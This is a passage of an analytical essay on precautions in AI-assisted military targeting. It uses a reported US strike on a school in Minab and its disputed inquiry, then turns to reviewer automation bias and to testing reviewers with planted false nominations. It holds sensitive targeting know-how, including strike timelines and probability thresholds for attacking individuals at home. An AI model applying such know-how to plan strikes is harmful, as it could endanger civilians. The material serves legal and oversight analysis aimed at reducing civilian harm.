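Just Security also stresses that the school was a fixed site and that American access was not denied. That seems to overstate access to Iranian airspace on the first morning of a war, but it hardly affects the argument, because checking a satellite image did not require flying a drone over Minab. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), published within two weeks of the strike, likewise treated the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

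Just Security reports that three missiles struck the compound, and that after the first, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second then hit. If the force launched the missiles one after another, someone may have been able to check the first result and cancel the rest. If it launched them together on a fixed programme, the last useful check came before the first launch. Planners who choose a method that allows no reassessment have even more reason to confirm the target beforehand.

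### Disputed figures and an unpublished inquiry

Accounts also differ on how many people died. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the general prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156 in early April. He counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. Of the 120 pupils killed, 73 were boys, although most reports describe a girls' school.

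| Source of the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Minab's general prosecutor | 156, including 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission | At least 156 |
| Bloomberg | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
| Just Security | At least 165 |
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 adults |

The highest figures in other reports are at least 175 deaths, in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), and about 180, in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Reports also differ on whom the number 168 counts. Military Times gives it as the minimum for all the dead, while Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media gave it for children alone. The itemised count of 156 looks like the most reliable minimum. The UN mission reached the same number, but it also used official Iranian statements, so its figure may not be fully independent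 of the prosecutor's.

The American investigation moved quickly at first. A US official told AP (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. By 11 March, a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that a formal investigation would interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. Investigators sent their findings to CENTCOM in April. An official later said the process had since been delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

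In mid-October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until at least after the congressional elections on 3 November. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on, although other officials had been saying for several months that it was nearly complete. A defence bill in the House would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and a Senate draft also calls for its release. Until the Pentagon publishes it, outsiders cannot compare the claim that staff ignored alerts with the claim that they expected Maven to find the problem.

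### The UN mission's finding

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its own conclusions on 17 September 2026. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, videos and remains of munitions. The mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base next door. It counted two hits on the school, not three.

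The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires, so AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* describes the finding more accurately than headlines that treat the crime as proven.

An attack is indiscriminate in law if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, so even a missile aimed precisely at a school can be indiscriminate. The mission's finding that the strike was indiscriminate appears to be connected with verification through the attackers' state of mind. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators said US forces acted recklessly before the strike. People generally act recklessly when they know of a serious risk and take it anyway.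 On that reading, the fault would lie in attacking without resolving a known risk that the building was civilian.

Just Security is more cautious about criminal liability. Its analysis, written early in the military inquiry, says a breach of the duty to verify is hard to deny. But it argues that a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge, and that nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known the building was a school. It considers a court martial for dereliction of duty more realistic, because negligence can be enough for that offence.

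The disagreement depends partly on the legal test and partly on unpublished facts. If staff saw a warning about this record and dismissed it, the mission's finding of recklessness is much easier to defend. If they honestly believed that several colleagues and a computer system had already checked the record, negligence seems a better description. Either way, the missing check could breach the duty to verify, which does not require proof of a crime.

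The United States has denied the mission's claims, according to Outlook India, and has withdrawn from the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports. Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* reports that he later said he was not sure who was responsible and would accept the result of the Pentagon's investigation.

### Changes to Maven after the strike

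Bloomberg reports that Palantir has since developed new functions for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for inconsistencies or information that could disqualify it. If these functions work, they could do what some CENTCOM staff wrongly assumed the system already did. Their development weakens any future claim that an automated search for stale records is impracticable, although it does not prove that Palantir could have supplied them before the war.

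The functions could also make reviews worse if staff treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is valid. Suppose 20 buildings on a list of 1,000 are no longer military. Analysts who compare every building with a recent image would miss two of them, while staff who rely only on the software's warnings would miss four.

| Method (invented example) | Errors left on the list |
|---|---|
| Analysts only | 2 |
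| Software only | 4 |
| Both, if they miss different cases independently | 0.4 on average |

Adding the software to the analysts' work removes most of the remaining errors, while replacing the analysts with it doubles them. If the software and the analysts use the same old images, they will tend to miss the same buildings, and the combined result will be worse than 0.4. In that case, buying newer images may save more civilians than improving the software.

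The new functions also need access to all the systems that hold relevant information. An automated search of the main database would not have found the 2019 note, because the analyst had recorded it elsewhere. Before relying on such a search, a force should test it on buildings with a confirmed change of use, including some for which the only evidence is outside the main database.

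## Reviewing targets found during an operation

The school at Minab had been in a target database for years. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), military AI is mostly designed to help identify unknown or moving targets, and currently helps less with fixed sites like the school. In dynamic targeting, the software may nominate a truck or a person that was not on any target list that morning.

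Under the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, dynamic targeting follows the same steps in substance as deliberate targeting, but with different timing. Staff usually take 72 to 96 hours to prepare a day's planned air missions. For a target that appears during the operation, they may have to finish the same work in minutes.

### From finding a target to striking it

American forces call the steps find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The phrase goes back to 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on Earth. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

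The table follows the steps in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) and adds the main question for a reviewer at each one.

| Step | What the force does | What a reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detects something that may be a target | Is it worth a closer look? |
| Fix | Focuses sensors on it, identifies it and works out its exact position | What or who is it, and where? |
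| Track | Keeps it under observation | Is this still the same person or object? |
| Target | Checks the law and the rules of engagement, estimates civilian harm, chooses a weapon and approves the attack | May the force attack it here and now? |
| Engage | Sends the order and strikes | Has anything changed since the approval? |
| Assess | Examines the result | Did the weapon hit what the reviewer approved? |

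Positive identification is part of the "fix" step. Here the term means working out what something is from its observable characteristics, such as its appearance or electronic emissions, although American rules of engagement have used it for a level of certainty. Legal validation comes later, at the start of the "target" step. The order matters because a lawyer's advice that the force may bomb a launcher can be correct but useless if the supposed launcher is a truck carrying pipes.

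Allies don't all apply these steps to the same targets. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy said that forces acquire positive identification during execution only in dynamic targeting. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has since replaced that edition. Under American doctrine, forces also run planned targets through the six steps to confirm or change the earlier decisions, which looks like the safer practice after Minab.

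According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a force that loses track of a target will probably have to repeat the "fix" step, and perhaps the "find" step. Suppose a reviewer approves an attack on a white pickup, which then disappears under a bridge for 15 seconds. When a white pickup comes out on the other side, the reviewer has to identify it again. Tracking software that automatically gives this pickup the old label would hide the need to identify it again.

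An armed drone can sometimes complete every step by itself, with a much shorter approval process. This saves time, but one crew watching one video feed does work that several people with separate information might otherwise have done. Outsiders can't tell how American forces guard against this in practice, because the detailed manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

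### Urgency, opportunity and haste

American doctrine uses one label for targets that are urgent for different reasons. The *Commander's Handbook for Joint Time-Sensitive Targeting*, from US Joint Forces Command, quotes a definition of "time-sensitive targets" that covers targets that endanger friendly forces, or soon will, and "highly lucrative, fleeting targets of opportunity". The US Air Force adds that people also use the label for important targets that are not time-sensitive, such as a higher headquarters. It warns that this may harm decisions about whether and how to strike.

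A reviewer who sees the label should therefore ask what would happen if the force waited.

| Situation | What waiting may cost | What is usually feasible |
|---|---|---|
| A launcher is about to fire, or troops are under attack | Lives, within seconds or minutes | Every useful check that fits before the enemy can act |
| An enemy commander is leaving a compound | This chance to strike him | Checks until the chance passes, then letting him go if doubt remains |
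| Headquarters wants 50 decisions by evening | Little or nothing | Any check that would be feasible without the deadline |

Even a real threat usually leaves some time for review. The time available is

T(review) = T(threat) − T(order) − T(weapon)

The time available for review is the time until the enemy can act, minus the time needed to send the order and the time the weapon needs to reach the target. If a launcher can fire again in 120 seconds, the order takes 10 seconds and the weapon takes 40, the reviewer has 70 seconds. Approving after five seconds would give up 65 seconds of checking for no gain in safety.

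The estimate of 120 seconds may be wrong. If the crew might be ready in 60 seconds, a cautious officer will allow only ten seconds for review. But the staff should still have an estimate, because the Joint Chiefs' doctrine includes the target's time characteristics in the results of the "fix" step. A force that never made an estimate will struggle to show that it had only five seconds for review.

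What a force loses by waiting to strike a fleeting target depends on whether it can find the target again. If it usually finds enemy commanders again within a week, it loses much less by letting one go than if the chance were unlikely to return. The target's importance also matters. American doctrine allows a commander in a major operation to accept more risk to civilians in order to destroy weapons of mass destruction quickly, while a limited operation may call for slower coordination.

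Haste is harder to defend when no outside event forces it. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026), Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the current American approach to military AI in general as sprinting with scissors as fast as possible. Deciding faster than the enemy is an advantage in war, as his critics could fairly reply, but mainly when the enemy is about to move or shoot.

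The rule on doubt also applies when a decision is urgent. Troops under fire may shoot back at a gunman they can see firing, but a lack of time to look does not allow them to treat everyone in the street as a gunman.

### What an earlier review can supply

According to the Joint Chiefs, the key to handling time-sensitive targets is to do as much coordination and decision-making as possible in advance. Days before an operation, lawyers can decide that the enemy's rocket launchers are military objectives, and analysts can classify a particular man as a fighter and record their sources. Commanders can decide how much risk to accept, and staff can map the hospitals and schools. The reviewer then does not have to repeat any of this work in 70 seconds.

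Work done before the attack cannot establish that the man on the screen is the one described in the target file, exactly where he is, or who is next to him. Somebody has to check these facts at the time of the attack, and whether the target's status has changed.

How long a finding about status remains valid depends on its legal basis. Schmitt and Schauss hold that an attacker may target any member of an organised armed group, whereas the ICRC's guidance limits this to members with a continuous combat function. Under both views, a fighter normally remains targetable between battles, so a reviewer can rely on a sound and recent classification. A civilian who joins the fighting loses protection only "for such time" as he takes part. Lawyers disagree about when that time begins and ends, but agree that an attack must fall within it. For example, if a farmer who belongs to no armed group fired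 a mortar last week, the record of that act does not justify attacking him today while he is ploughing.

An attacker may also be unsure whether an object is a military objective. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a house that fighters once used to store weapons. The attacker may not know whether they still use it or will use it again. Even a correctly classified fighter becomes protected from attack if he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight.

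It would help if analysts recorded what would invalidate their finding. A note such as "valid while he commands the rocket unit; brother sometimes uses his phone" gives a hurried reviewer two specific things to check, which is more useful than a confidence score.

### Cancelling or suspending an attack

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

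Article 57(2)(b) requires that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" but, unlike the duty to verify, does not specify who must act. This supports Quéguiner's view that it binds everyone involved, including the crew. The ICRC's study of customary law describes the duty as doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack, so a gunner does not breach it by failing to stop a shell already fired.

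The duty to verify still applies after a target is approved, although the words "becomes apparent" could suggest that an attacker may wait for evidence that the attack should be stopped. A force that switched off its cameras after each approval could therefore hardly rely on its own ignorance. American doctrine also calls for active checking. Under the Joint Chiefs' procedure, identification continues throughout the engagement so that staff notice changes that may affect the decision.

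To use this power, a reviewer needs a current view of the target and a description of what the approving officer authorised. A crew that sees only "Target 417: approved" may notice children in a courtyard without realising that the officer believed the building was empty.

The reviewer also needs a direct line to the crew and the authority to stop the attack without asking permission. American doctrine favours giving authority to engage to whoever has the best information. The argument for giving those people authority to stop is stronger, because a mistaken stop may lose a target but does not cause the irreversible harm of a mistaken strike. Human approval does not ensure control if nobody can withdraw it in time. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may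 not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

The reviewer has to know how late an attack can still be stopped. Suppose a crew can steer a missile away until five seconds before impact, and that an observer and the crew together need 12 seconds to notice a problem, report it and react. They then can't respond to anything that happens in the last 17 seconds before impact. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about 25 metres, and a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 170. The reviewer should therefore look well beyond the area that the explosion will affect, especially along roads.

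### What a phone at an address shows

+972 Magazine's disputed account describes a program called "Where's Daddy?" that reportedly alerted Israeli operators when a person on Lavender's list reached home. The program illustrates the difference between classifying a person and finding him. Wolf notes that the account doesn't explain how the program worked or which sensors it used. A phone is one plausible sensor.

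Wolf writes that the key question for verification is how likely the software is to report that someone has come home when he has not. Outsiders cannot estimate this without knowing what the system measured.

If the system followed phones, an alert would show roughly where a phone was. To conclude that the man was there too, an operator would have to assume that the location was accurate enough to identify a single home, that the man was carrying his own phone, and that he would still be there when the weapon arrived. His son might have carried the phone home, or the man might have plugged it in and gone out again.

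Each assumption may look fairly safe by itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that the phone is in the right home with a probability of 95 per cent. If so, there is an 85 per cent chance that the man brought it in, and if he did, a 95 per cent chance that he stays until the strike. The probability that he is there is

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

He may also be a civilian. If analysts were 94 per cent sure that he was a member, as in the earlier example with an independent source, the probability that a member would be in the home when the strike hit is about 72 per cent, assuming that no other member lives there. That is below the 80 per cent that Schmitt and Schauss's inequality gave for a junior fighter, although each separate figure was at least 85 per cent.

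If an analyst then recognises the man's voice in a call made as the phone arrived, the chance that he brought it in rises from 85 to 98 per cent, and the overall figure rises to about 83 per cent. This one recent check on who has the phone takes the case over the threshold, whereas another week of studying his old contacts would not have shown where he was.

*Know Your Enemy* (Marchant, 2019), which compares American, British and German practice, examines several incidents that Marchant links directly or indirectly to over-reliance on technology in targeting individuals. She also argues that better technology has raised the standard of intelligence expected of attackers over two decades, though she accepts that the standard is far from clear. If she is right, a force that could watch the doorway with a drone would struggle to justify a strike based only on the phone.

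### A truck firing rockets

In this hypothetical case, a drone films a truck firing rockets towards a town. The crew starts to reload, which takes about 120 seconds. Sending the order and delivering the weapon take 50 seconds in total, so the officer has about 70 seconds to decide whether to strike before the crew can fire again.

| Seconds | What happens | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software nominates the truck | Something here may be a launcher |
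| 0–10 | The reviewer replays the launch | The rockets came from this truck, not from behind it |
| 10–20 | Staff compare its position with those of friendly units | It is not a friendly launcher |
| 20–40 | The drone operator widens the view | Who and what is nearby |
| 40–55 | The officer chooses a small weapon and approves | The expected civilian harm is not excessive |
| 55–65 | The order reaches the aircraft | The aircrew has the same truck in view |
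| 65–105 | The weapon is in flight | The aircrew can still steer it away until about second 100 |

Fifty-five seconds is enough here because the reviewer can identify the truck by its use, without the driver's name or a file on his contacts. The lawyers had settled the legal status of enemy launchers before the operation.

If the crew drives off at second 35 with empty launch tubes, the town is no longer in immediate danger, so the force has no reason to strike within 70 seconds. The truck is now a fleeting target, and the drone can follow it until the truck reaches an open road. If the drone loses it among similar trucks and nobody can tell them apart, the force has to let it go.

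### A listed man's phone at home

In the second invented case, software reports at 9 p.m. that a junior fighter's phone has arrived at an apartment block. There is no sign that he is about to take part in an attack.

| Seconds | What happens | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The alert appears | A phone linked to a listed man is somewhere near this address |
| 0–30 | The reviewer opens his file | Analysts classified him three weeks ago from separate sources, so that finding can carry over |
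| 30–60 | The reviewer checks the accuracy of the location | The phone could be in any of four buildings |
| 60–180 | A drone operator reviews recent video | A woman and two children went into one of them, but nobody saw who had the phone |
| 180 | The reviewer decides to wait | Nothing new shows that the man is there |
| 36,000 | Someone leaves with the phone at seven in the morning | The drone operator can compare him with a recent photograph |

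At second 180, the lawful choice is to wait. A feasible check may establish who has the phone, and a ten-hour delay would do the force very little harm. Waiting is also ordinary under American doctrine, which directs staff to keep looking when they do not know what they have found. If no drone is free to watch the building, the force still cannot attack based on the alert alone, and the man's name stays on the list for another day.

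Confirming that the man in the photograph is at home would complete the identification but would not justify bombing the building. Wolf points out that attacking people at home appears to maximise harm to others, which mainly concerns the separate duty to minimise incidental harm. If the man walks to work alone along an empty road each morning, the attacker has to consider striking him there.

The answer could be different if the target were a senior commander expected to order an attack at ten o'clock that evening. People might die if the force waited until morning, so it could act with less information than it would otherwise want. But it would still have most of an hour to watch the entrances, listen for his voice and find out which of the four buildings he was in.

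## Testing whether reviewers catch errors or only approve

The reviewers in these two examples used the time they had to look for reasons not to strike. A force cannot assume that its own reviewers do the same. Some may be rubber-stamping, that is, approving whatever the machine recommends without a check that could change the outcome. A careful reviewer whose list has few errors and a careless one whose list has many both approve nearly everything, so their records look alike. To tell them apart, a force has to measure the detection rate, the share of false nominations that reviewers reject.

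### How approval becomes automatic

Automation bias can lead a person to accept wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the software gave no warning. The second error may have happened at Minab, where some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated records.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how often experts accept wrong advice. In the study, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but they abandoned correct estimates for the AI's wrong ones at a rate of about 7 per cent. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but no more frequent. Other studies have found conflicting evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely on machines more or less, so the common claim that it increases automation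 bias is not settled.

People also miss things they rarely see. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 per cent of them on average, even though they knew the proportion. In a review queue, false nominations are usually the rare items.

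Adding reviewers did not help the students, because the researchers combined their answers by majority vote. If each of three people spots an error with probability p, and they miss different cases independently, the majority spots it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three reviewers each have a probability p of catching an error and decide by majority, they are less likely to catch it than one reviewer alone whenever p is below one half. If one objection were enough to stop an approval, three reviewers who each catch 48.9 per cent of errors would together stop about 87 per cent. The gain would be smaller if they tended to miss the same errors, and this rule would also hold back more real targets.

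*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking a system's output can become more expensive as the system becomes more accurate, because errors become rarer. It cites an analysis in which supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as accuracy improves. Better software can still reduce the number of false nominations that reviewers approve, even if they catch a smaller share of them. If the share of false nominations fell from 10 to 1 per cent and the detection rate fell from 70 to 40 per cent, reviewers would approve six false nominations per 1,000 nominations reviewed, instead of 30. But a force that assumed reviewers still caught 70 per cent would expect only three.

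Fatigue probably matters too. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a finite resource, which implies that a reviewer who has already decided 300 cases may have little left for the next one. Their argument is philosophical, so a force would need to test it by comparing how often reviewers catch errors early and late in a shift.

Reviewers can also become less willing to reject when rejecting takes more work than approving. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to enter the correct figure for each one they rejected made fewer rejections than the others, though the effect was small and they also made fewer needless corrections. A targeting system that accepts an approval with one click but requires a written reason for a rejection gives reviewers the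 same incentive to approve. So does a quota of approved targets, because a reviewer who rejects a name has to find another to replace it.

Reviewers may also approve names because their superiors told them to. The officers who described Lavender said they had sweeping approval to adopt its lists. An officer in that position may distrust the software and approve its nominations anyway, which is obedience rather than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues make this distinction in their discussion of future research, where they write that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision by senior commanders. Training the officer to be more sceptical will not help much if his orders stay the same.

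### Two experiments on identifying targets

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two drone simulations with 135 students and 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each. Half the images carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's advice was random. Participants did not know this, although the robot had told them it could make mistakes.

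When the robot disagreed, the students changed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time and the online participants 67.3 per cent. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, and the online participants' from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. *Study* (2024), UC Merced's news release, rounds this to a fall from about 70 to about 50 per cent. These falls apply only to the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Over all rounds, final accuracy was probably about 63 per cent for the students and 53 per cent for the online group.

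Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed also became about 16 percentage points more confident in it, although the robot's agreement meant nothing. A commander therefore learns little from hearing that an analyst felt surer after the software agreed.

The main limitation is that participants had no way to check the robot's answers. The symbol had disappeared, nobody told them whether earlier answers were right, and the robot claimed to be programmed to process such images, so deferring to it may have been reasonable. The researchers say their task does not resemble real military procedures and recommend testing people with relevant expertise.

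Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had taken the same test earlier. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

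In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of these trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. For only those trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

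The paper also reports that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which it calls algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The cadets' figure is a share of 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if the researchers counted every easy round with AI advice. It therefore seems to include many cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

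It is also uncertain why the cadets did better. In practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 per cent, which is close to chance. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy in practice, but the public had taken the test three years earlier, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. Military training is a plausible explanation, but this comparison cannot confirm it. Cadets are also not experienced targeting officers, and the experiment did not test whether they would miss an error that the software failed to flag.

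The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the description of their adviser mentioned extensive testing. This is sensible if the testing was relevant. But if a force tells reviewers that a system is well tested, they will probably defer to it more, even in places where nobody has tested it.

Participants deferred to the software much more in the drone simulation than in the aircraft test, perhaps because only the aircraft test gave them evidence to check. This explanation is tentative because the tasks differ in other ways, but it supports giving reviewers the original evidence rather than only warning them that the software can be wrong.

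### When the machine's answer comes first

Participants in both experiments gave their own answer before they saw any advice. *First Impressions* (2026) notes that many studies of AI advice use this order. For a reviewer of nominations the order is reversed, because the machine has proposed the person as a target before the reviewer opens the file. The error rates from these experiments therefore do not carry over directly and may well be too low.

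Some evidence suggests that early advice has more influence. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw a misleading number either before or after the relevant information, then estimated a quantity. Their estimates were 51 per cent of the way from the misleading number to the truth when they saw that number first, and 68 per cent when they saw it last. This support is weak because the preprint's stated effect size does not match its averages.

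Medical studies have found similar results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people diagnosed X-ray images before seeing any feedback, and wrong feedback reduced their accuracy by only 4.8 percentage points, or 9.6 among students. Diagnosing first may explain part of this difference, but the tasks and readers also differed.

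Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, varied when participants saw software's advice within a single task. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, and the software was right 92.5 per cent of the time. In some trials its answer appeared immediately, while in others participants had to ask for it or saw it only if it contradicted their own. They followed the advice less in this last arrangement, but none of the arrangements changed overall accuracy.

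When advice is usually right, people who resist it avoid some errors and make others, and overall accuracy counts both equally. In targeting, a wrong rejection may let a fighter live longer, while a wrong approval may kill a civilian. A force could therefore reasonably prefer an order of review that reduces wrong approvals, even if accuracy stays the same. But Kokje and colleagues did not find that giving advice only on request significantly reduced errors when the software was wrong, possibly because there were too few such cases.

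Hiding the score until the reviewer has decided does not fully restore the reviewer's independence. If the queue contains only nominations, the reviewer knows that the machine nominated everyone in it. To get an independent first judgement, the force would have to mix in people the system did not nominate, preferably ones just below the cut-off, and ask the reviewer to classify everyone before revealing the scores. With equal numbers of each, this doubles the work, so a force might do it only for a sample.

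### Which countermeasures have support

Cognitive forcing functions are measures that make people think before they see or accept advice. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in single decisions. However, three such measures failed in a study where 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which asking people why the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance. Users in that research often found the most effective measures frustrating, so a unit under pressure may well switch them off.

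*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes another approach, which is to show reviewers the evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. A file might list a man's calls to a militant next to a record showing that the militant is his brother. This works only if someone has looked for evidence of an innocent explanation.

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less work than solving the problem alone. A link that opens the original call at the relevant minute is therefore more likely to help than a page of reasoning about the call.

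A force shouldn't judge changes to its review process by how much reviewers like them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the display for checking an AI agent's work. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks, and many were highly confident while missing hidden defects. They had often made only general checks that could not have revealed the problem, much as a target reviewer might confirm only that a nominated person is a man.

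Choosing reviewers who are sceptical of AI may help. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, such people caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

Training with deliberately wrong recommendations is also promising. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends it for clinicians. A field experiment by Epping and colleagues offers indirect support. On a platform where people label medical images, 20 per cent of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in images with known answers and told people whether they had labelled them correctly. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in these feedback images from 20 to 50 per cent, people also missed fewer cancerous cells among the ordinary images.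 A targeting unit could give reviewers practice files, half of them false, and tell them afterwards what they missed.

### What a rejection rate shows

Suppose that 10 per cent of nominations are false and reviewers reject 1 per cent. Out of 1,000 nominations, 100 are false and reviewers reject ten. Even if all ten rejections are right, they have caught only a tenth of the errors. More generally,

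detection rate ≤ rejection rate / share of nominations that are false

The rejection rate sets only an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers catch. If a list of 1,000 names contains 100 errors, reviewers who reject 10 per cent of the list might catch all 100, but they will catch only about ten if they reject names at random. A 1 per cent rejection rate could also mean that reviewers caught every error, if only 1 per cent of nominations are false. The force therefore needs a separate estimate of the error rate, for example from a full review of a random sample.

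Changing the cut-off score can test reviewers without any extra cases. In the earlier invented example, lowering the cut-off from the middle to the low setting reduced the share of correct nominations from 65 to 39 per cent. Reviewers who were checking the files should then reject many more names. If they still reject 1 per cent, their decisions probably depend very little on what the files contain.

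The next table shows the effect of different detection rates on 1,000 nominations, 100 of which are false. The calculations assume that reviewers never reject a true target.

| Detection rate | False nominations rejected | False nominations approved | Share of approvals that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 9.1% |
| 30% | 30 | 70 | 7.2% |
| 70% | 70 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 2.2% |

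Raising detection from 30 to 80 per cent prevents 50 false approvals, but the share of approvals that are correct rises only from about 93 to 98 per cent.

### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure the detection rate is to put known false nominations into the queue and count how many of them reviewers reject. If they reject 35 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 56 to 81 per cent. If they reject 140 of 200, the estimate is the same but the interval narrows to about 63 to 76 per cent.

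Fifty cases are enough to distinguish a process that catches most errors from one that catches hardly any, but too few to rank individual reviewers. If five reviewers get ten cases each and one catches seven, that person's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 89 per cent.

The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82 per cent of slips such as swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules. If four-fifths of the planted errors were slips and the rest required understanding the rules, reviewers with the same abilities would catch about 72 per cent. If the real nominations contained these errors in the opposite proportions, those reviewers would catch only about 41 per cent.

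A targeting unit should test reviewers with several kinds of error, such as a mistranslated message, a phone that now belongs to a relative, and a civilian whose accurate call records look suspicious, and report the results for each kind separately. If reviewers have no access to outside information, they may score low on the last kind because they lack sources rather than because they are careless.

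If the test contained only false nominations, reviewers could score 100 per cent by rejecting everything, so it also needs confirmed true ones. Reviewers who reject 70 per cent of the false nominations can tell the two apart fairly well if they reject only 5 per cent of the true ones, but not at all if they reject 70 per cent of those too.

People find rare errors harder to notice, so reviewers may perform better in a test where half the cases are false than they do in ordinary work. Planting fifty false cases among 5,000 nominations barely changes the proportion of false cases, and reviewers should not know which cases are tests. A higher proportion is useful in training, but training scores are not a good estimate of performance in operations.

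Planting test cases in a live system is dangerous because a reviewer may approve one. The safest method is to replay old files in a separate copy of the system that cannot send orders. If the force tests the live queue, it should use invented people without real locations, and both the software and a named officer should block any planted case from reaching a strike list.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes in both directions. A force could do the same in tests where reviewers judge each target before seeing the machine's answer. If the machine's advice led reviewers to correct 30 wrong answers and to change 12 right answers to wrong ones, it helped overall, but the force should still check whether reviewers approved an attack on a civilian in any of those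 12 cases.

### What review times and logs can prove

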